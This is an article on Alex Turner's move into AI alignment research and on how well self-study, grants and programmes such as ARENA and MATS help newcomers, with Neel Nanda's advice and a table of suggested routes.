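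He finished his doctorate in 2022, after six years, and moved to Berkeley for a postdoctoral position at CHAI. That year he and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, which holds that people and trained AI systems have many goals, activated by different situations, rather than a single fixed one. In 2023 he turned to steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a language model's internal activity while it runs to change what it writes. He had joined Google DeepMind by November 2023, and in 2026 he still listed his job as research scientist on its Scalable Alignment team.

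Turner doesn't regret leaving chemistry, which he says would have been awful for him, but he is much more critical of the research he left it for. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, he called attainable utility preservation "pointless" for aligning AGI (AI with general abilities at or above the human level), though he thought it was cool that it worked. He had stayed too long with impact measures and power-seeking because they were comfortable, clearly bounded problems and he enjoyed proving theorems.

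A commenter who had also given up on impact measures asked Turner why he wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner. Turner replied that he found it hard to believe in a future where people said alignment might not have been solved without that work. The commenter found it plausible, because others might use Turner's definitions to build systems that don't seek power. The commenter had also often shown the paper to researchers at "DM", presumably DeepMind, who took a formal NeurIPS paper more seriously than the earlier informal essays.

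By October 2024 Turner worried about this kind of influence. He was proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis, but thought the papers had wrongly treated reward as the agent's goal. In his view, reward during training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, and the trained system need not be trying to get reward. A theorem about agents that maximise reward perfectly may therefore have little bearing on the systems people actually train. He sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper so that it would stop misleading people. The persuasion the commenter mentioned is a benefit only if the paper persuades people of something true about such systems, and Turner had come to doubt that it did.

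Turner was less critical of impact measures in 2024 than in 2022. He had expected AGI to come from robots and simulated games, and language models had made the example of the robot and the vase seem dated. A robot that understands language would probably know that its owner wanted the vase intact, and would break it only by accident. He thought his method might one day get AI agents to check with people before doing anything drastic, but that asking them to check might be enough.

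Turner also came to distrust the story he had told himself about his career. In 2018 he had thought of himself as an "upstart alignment researcher", bright-eyed, learning a lot and making friends. After his wrist injury the story no longer fitted, and he felt that nothing would go as it should. He probably already saw himself as an upstart when he wrote "Swimming Upstream", in which he rejected a different story, that he had to study for years before he was worthy of the problem.

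## Whether the route works for other people

Turner's story shows that one person managed to move into alignment research through self-study in 2018, but not how often this works, since people who study alone for a year and then give up rarely write about it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 people try and 10 get into the field. If half of those 10 publish an account and only one in thirty of the others does, a reader will find five stories of success and three of failure, even though 90 people failed.

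A single story also makes it hard to see how much depended on timing. Neel Nanda, who studies what happens inside AI models (interpretability) at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that his quick rise was "mostly luck". He entered the field when it was tiny and about to grow, so he soon became one of its most experienced people.

Turner started with several advantages: he was a doctoral student with a computer science degree, he had done well in mathematics, and he had met people at CFAR. A reader can now make contacts fairly easily by joining a course or posting work online, and can learn to program without a degree. A doctoral place takes much longer to get, though a grant can replace the income that Turner's provided while he studied. Nobody can acquire a good record in school mathematics afterwards, but two weeks with the first chapters of Axler should give a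 reader some idea of whether they can learn to write proofs and enjoy it.

### People who read the same books

One LessWrong writer started with Halmos's set theory partly because Soares and Turner had. *In set theory, everything is a set* describes how the writer got stuck on an exercise about pooling the members of a set's members. If the set is {{1, 2}, {3}}, the pool is {1, 2, 3}, and both {1, 2} and {3} are subsets of it. The exercise was to prove that a set's members are always subsets of the pool. The writer couldn't see how to pool the members of a number, then remembered that in Halmos's book numbers are sets too.

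One commenter preferred type theory, a different foundation for mathematics, but later said that the choice of foundation matters little and that only mathematical logic really requires the axioms of set theory. The writer replied that they had wanted a starting point and an easy place to practise proofs. Halmos's book is fine for that, but so are many others, including some on subjects that alignment researchers use more. The writer had not yet finished set theory and planned to study linear algebra next.

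Udell also named Turner and Soares as inspirations, and posted notes on Halmos, Axler and a probability textbook by E. T. Jaynes. Readers found mistakes in the notes. Udell (2023) wrote in *Linear Algebra Done Right, Axler* that a map's determinant is negative when the map flips every vector. A reader pointed out that flipping every vector in a plane is a half-turn, which has a determinant of (−1) × (−1) = 1. Another reader corrected Udell's definition of an invariant subspace, which required every vector in it to stay where it was, when the vectors only have to stay inside the subspace. Turner had worried about making mistakes like these without noticing, and posting notes is an easy way to let other people catch them.

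In 2023 Udell co-authored work on steering vectors with Turner. This is a good outcome for someone who followed Turner's example, but it's hard to tell how much the books contributed, since adding a steering vector to a model takes only a little linear algebra.

### Paid study

Jay, a software engineer with three and a half years of work experience, left a much fuller record. His degree had included little mathematics. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's future, gave him 75% of his usual pay for six months of study, plus money for tutoring and computing.

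Jay aimed for 25 hours of concentrated work a week and managed about 20, or roughly 430 hours over five months. That is not far below the total Soares reported. He had expected to need a full linear algebra course before using PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. After asking people at the labs where he wanted to work, he dropped many of the prerequisites and learned mathematics alongside programming. He replicated some reinforcement learning algorithms, switched to the kind of network behind language models, and got into MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers.

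He got little done there. He had applied to any mentor who might take him, the projects weren't ready when he arrived, and he spent part of his time trying to fill gaps in his mathematics. He later called this counterproductive, because he was never going to catch up with people who had mathematics degrees and olympiad experience, and he could have been improving his engineering instead. He also worked through Axler, which taught him well what a basis is, but he thinks it took more time and rigour than he needed.

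Jay then tried interpretability. He gave up partway through a two-week trial project for Nanda's part of MATS, but by then he had accepted six months of funding for other interpretability work. He ended up doing engineering tasks for his collaborator, Joseph Bloom. Jay gives an example to explain why this helped. Suppose Bloom is five times as productive as Jay at research but only twice as productive at engineering. A day of Jay's engineering then saves Bloom half a day, which is enough time for Bloom to do as much research as Jay would in two and a half days.

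At the end of that year, the UK government's AI task force hired Jay to work on testing AI models. His study had got him into the field, but he relied mainly on his engineering and his experience with language models when he looked for this job. He had also decided in advance to leave the field if he couldn't get a job and two funding applications failed.

MIRI also paid people to study, though it chose machine learning rather than the mathematics in its research guide. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $150,000 for MIRI's retraining programme, to help programmers leave their jobs for three to six months. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* (2018) dates the award to June 2018, the month Turner published "Swimming Upstream".

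Buck Shlegeris, who ran the programme, reported on the first three people to receive three-month grants. Two had finished, and both had replicated several papers on deep reinforcement learning. One then got a job in AI safety, and the other became a data scientist and hoped to move into safety later. Two people are too few to give a success rate. Shlegeris had also met all three while recruiting for MIRI, so they were probably stronger than most people who study alone.

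In a larger follow-up, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) searched online for the results of 23 grants after at least two years. Six had gone better than expected and five about as well as expected. Three had fallen short of the fund's hopes, three had failed, and he found very little information on the other six. The success rate was therefore between 48%, if those six all failed, and 74%, if they all went well. When Sempere followed up on a few grants, he learned of work that was unpublished or hard to find, so some of the missing results did exist.

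These grants paid for many things besides study, including videos about alignment and a community centre in Moscow, so the success rate for people learning on their own could be quite different. Sempere noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better. He kept most of his individual verdicts private to avoid hurting people who had taken a reasonable risk, but this also means that newcomers can't learn from the failures. A manager of the fund later said that it had no public figures on study grants. The fund's informal impression was that they often helped, and it was arranging outside evaluations.

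### Courses and fellowships

People who want to work on alignment now have much more organised help than Turner had. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has trained more than 7,000 people since 2022, and hundreds of them work in AI safety, according to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Training Programs*. If "hundreds" means between 200 and 900, about 3% to 13% of those trained work in the field. Many people take an introductory course just to find out what the subject is about, so this isn't necessarily a poor result.

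The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) teaches machine learning engineering in London to people who want to do technical work. The course lasts four to five weeks, and the first week, a review of neural networks, is optional. For the round in January and February 2026, applicants took a coding test and an interview, and ARENA offered participants food and accommodation and reimbursed their travel. ARENA reported that the 29 participants in that round rated their enjoyment at 9.7 out of 10, and that the 26 in the May and June round rated theirs at 8.8.

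These ratings suggest that ARENA is a pleasant way to learn, but they don't measure its effect on careers. Former participants have gone on to MATS and to engineering jobs at safety organisations, but many were already well qualified when they arrived. ARENA reported that in an earlier round of 33 people, ten had worked as software engineers at top companies for more than four years, and four had at least the equivalent of a doctorate.

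MATS is more competitive, accepting about 4% to 7% of applicants, and it pays better. Fellows do research full-time under a mentor, and the autumn 2026 programme ran for ten weeks in Berkeley and London. For the programme starting in January 2027, MATS offers $19,200, another $24,000 for computing, and free housing and food. Fellows can also apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of recent applicants got one, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*.

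In January, MATS (2026) reported that about 80% of its alumni were working in AI safety or security. It now reports 75% for those who took part before 2026. Both figures are impressive, but MATS chooses people who already look likely to succeed, and some of them would have found work in the field anyway. MATS could learn more about its effect by comparing people it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected.

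In a voluntary survey, 32 MATS alumni mentioned better research or technical skills as something they had gained, according to an unsigned analysis on a website that isn't MATS's own. A stronger CV got 30 mentions, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. Satisfied alumni are more likely to answer such a survey, and alumni may misjudge what helped them. Still, someone who studies alone has to find another way to get a reference and introductions to future employers. MATS tells applicants to do this partly by publishing, and counts blog posts and open-source projects as evidence of ability. It also encourages people to reapply, and some get in only after several attempts.

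### When to start a project

Neel Nanda advises people to start research much sooner than they would if they worked through the MIRI research guide. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), he allows at most a month of full-time study, or about 200 hours, for someone who already knows basic Python and some machine learning. Turner's exercises in Axler alone would take more than a third of that time, even at ten minutes each.

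Nanda wants people to run experiments even during this first month. One of his exercises is to build a steering vector, the tool Turner took up in 2023. A learner gets a language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, feeds them to a small model, and records the lists of numbers that represent each prompt halfway through the network. The learner averages the lists for each group and subtracts the sad average from the happy one. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), the steering vector would be (2, −1), though the real lists have hundreds of numbers. Adding the vector while the small model writes should make its text happier, and a second language model can rate whether it does. The vector's strength makes a big difference, so it's worth trying several multiples.

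After the first month, Nanda suggests two to four weeks of throwaway projects of one to five days each, with at least an hour after each one to work out what went wrong. The learner then works on harder questions in one- or two-week sprints, dropping the project after each sprint unless it looks really promising. A full-time learner would therefore start their first serious project after about two months. Nanda thinks public research is the best credential for getting a job or a mentor, and that it matters little whether the person did it in a famous doctoral programme or alone.

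When a reader asked how long to spend choosing a field before starting, Nanda answered that a weekend on a small project would probably teach them more about whether the work suits them than a lot of reading. He often sees people spend all their time looking for the best thing to do without doing any of it.

His timetable is for interpretability, which he considers unusually easy to learn alone. The experiments are cheap, and a learner can often see a result within minutes. Theoretical work gives much slower feedback and needs more preparation. The Alignment Research Center, which looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, asks MATS applicants for a strong mathematical background. In *Announcement Learning Theory Online Course*, Gergely and Kōshin offer a six-week introduction to mathematical alignment. They expect students to be at the level of a university mathematics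 major already, but don't require the degree.

One of the course's topics is sample complexity, or how many examples a learner needs. Suppose a learner has 1,000 candidate rules and wants to discard any that are wrong more than 10% of the time. The chance that such a rule passes 94 random tests without an error is less than 0.9 multiplied by itself 94 times, which is about 1 in 20,000. Even if all 1,000 rules are that bad, the chance that any of them passes is below 1,000 in 20,000, or 5%. So 94 examples are enough to be 95% sure that every surviving rule is right at least 90% of the time. Theorists look for arguments like this in much harder cases, for example when the learner is part of the world it is learning about, so someone who wants to join them needs to learn to write proofs early.

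Learning mathematics more widely than one project requires may also be useful. Jay mentions the alignment researcher John Wentworth's view that much of the benefit of knowing a lot of mathematics is being able to recognise a problem when it comes up. This supports a broad survey better than it supports 500 exercises from one book, because a person can look up the details once they know which subject they need. Jay planned to use such a survey and to think of a few real problems for each branch of mathematics, which would give him some practice in recognising them.

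AI systems now prove research-level theorems and write most of the code at some leading AI companies, so a newcomer has less reason to practise routine proofs and programming for speed. MATS's admissions process gives some idea of what mentors still want from people. For January 2027, MATS tests applicants to its empirical track on technical skill and on research taste, which is judgement about what is worth trying. Its rules for autumn 2026 barred applicants from using language models unless a test or form explicitly allowed it. For summer 2026, according to the unsigned analysis of MATS, research skills made up half of an empirical applicant's score and technical skills made up 35%, with mathematics accounting for 7% of the total. It still makes sense to learn enough by hand to tell whether an experiment or theorem answers the question. Turner came to doubt his work on power-seeking because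 of what the theorems assumed about reward, and having an AI system check every line of the proofs would not have settled his doubt.

### Choosing a route

The time limits in this table are rough, and someone who studies part-time will need longer.

| Starting position | Study first | First work to show | When to stop or change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer with little mathematics | Machine learning basics for about a month, with linear algebra alongside | A replicated result or a small experiment, with code and a write-up | Several small projects go badly but the engineering goes well: look for engineering work. No job and two failed funding applications: consider leaving the field |
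| Strong in mathematics, little programming | One theoretical topic, such as learning theory, and enough Python to test examples | A proof of a small result, or a worked example that exposes a gap in an existing argument | After two or three months, still unable to state an open problem precisely: get a mentor or try experimental work |
| Doctoral student in another field | A survey of open problems, then whatever the chosen problem requires | A research proposal with a working test and a list of its failures | Researchers in the area see no promise in it: try another problem before giving up the current place |
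| New to both programming and university mathematics | An introductory alignment course, Python and an easy linear algebra book | A short program or explanation that readers can check | After three months, the exercises are no easier and no more enjoyable: look at policy or operations work |
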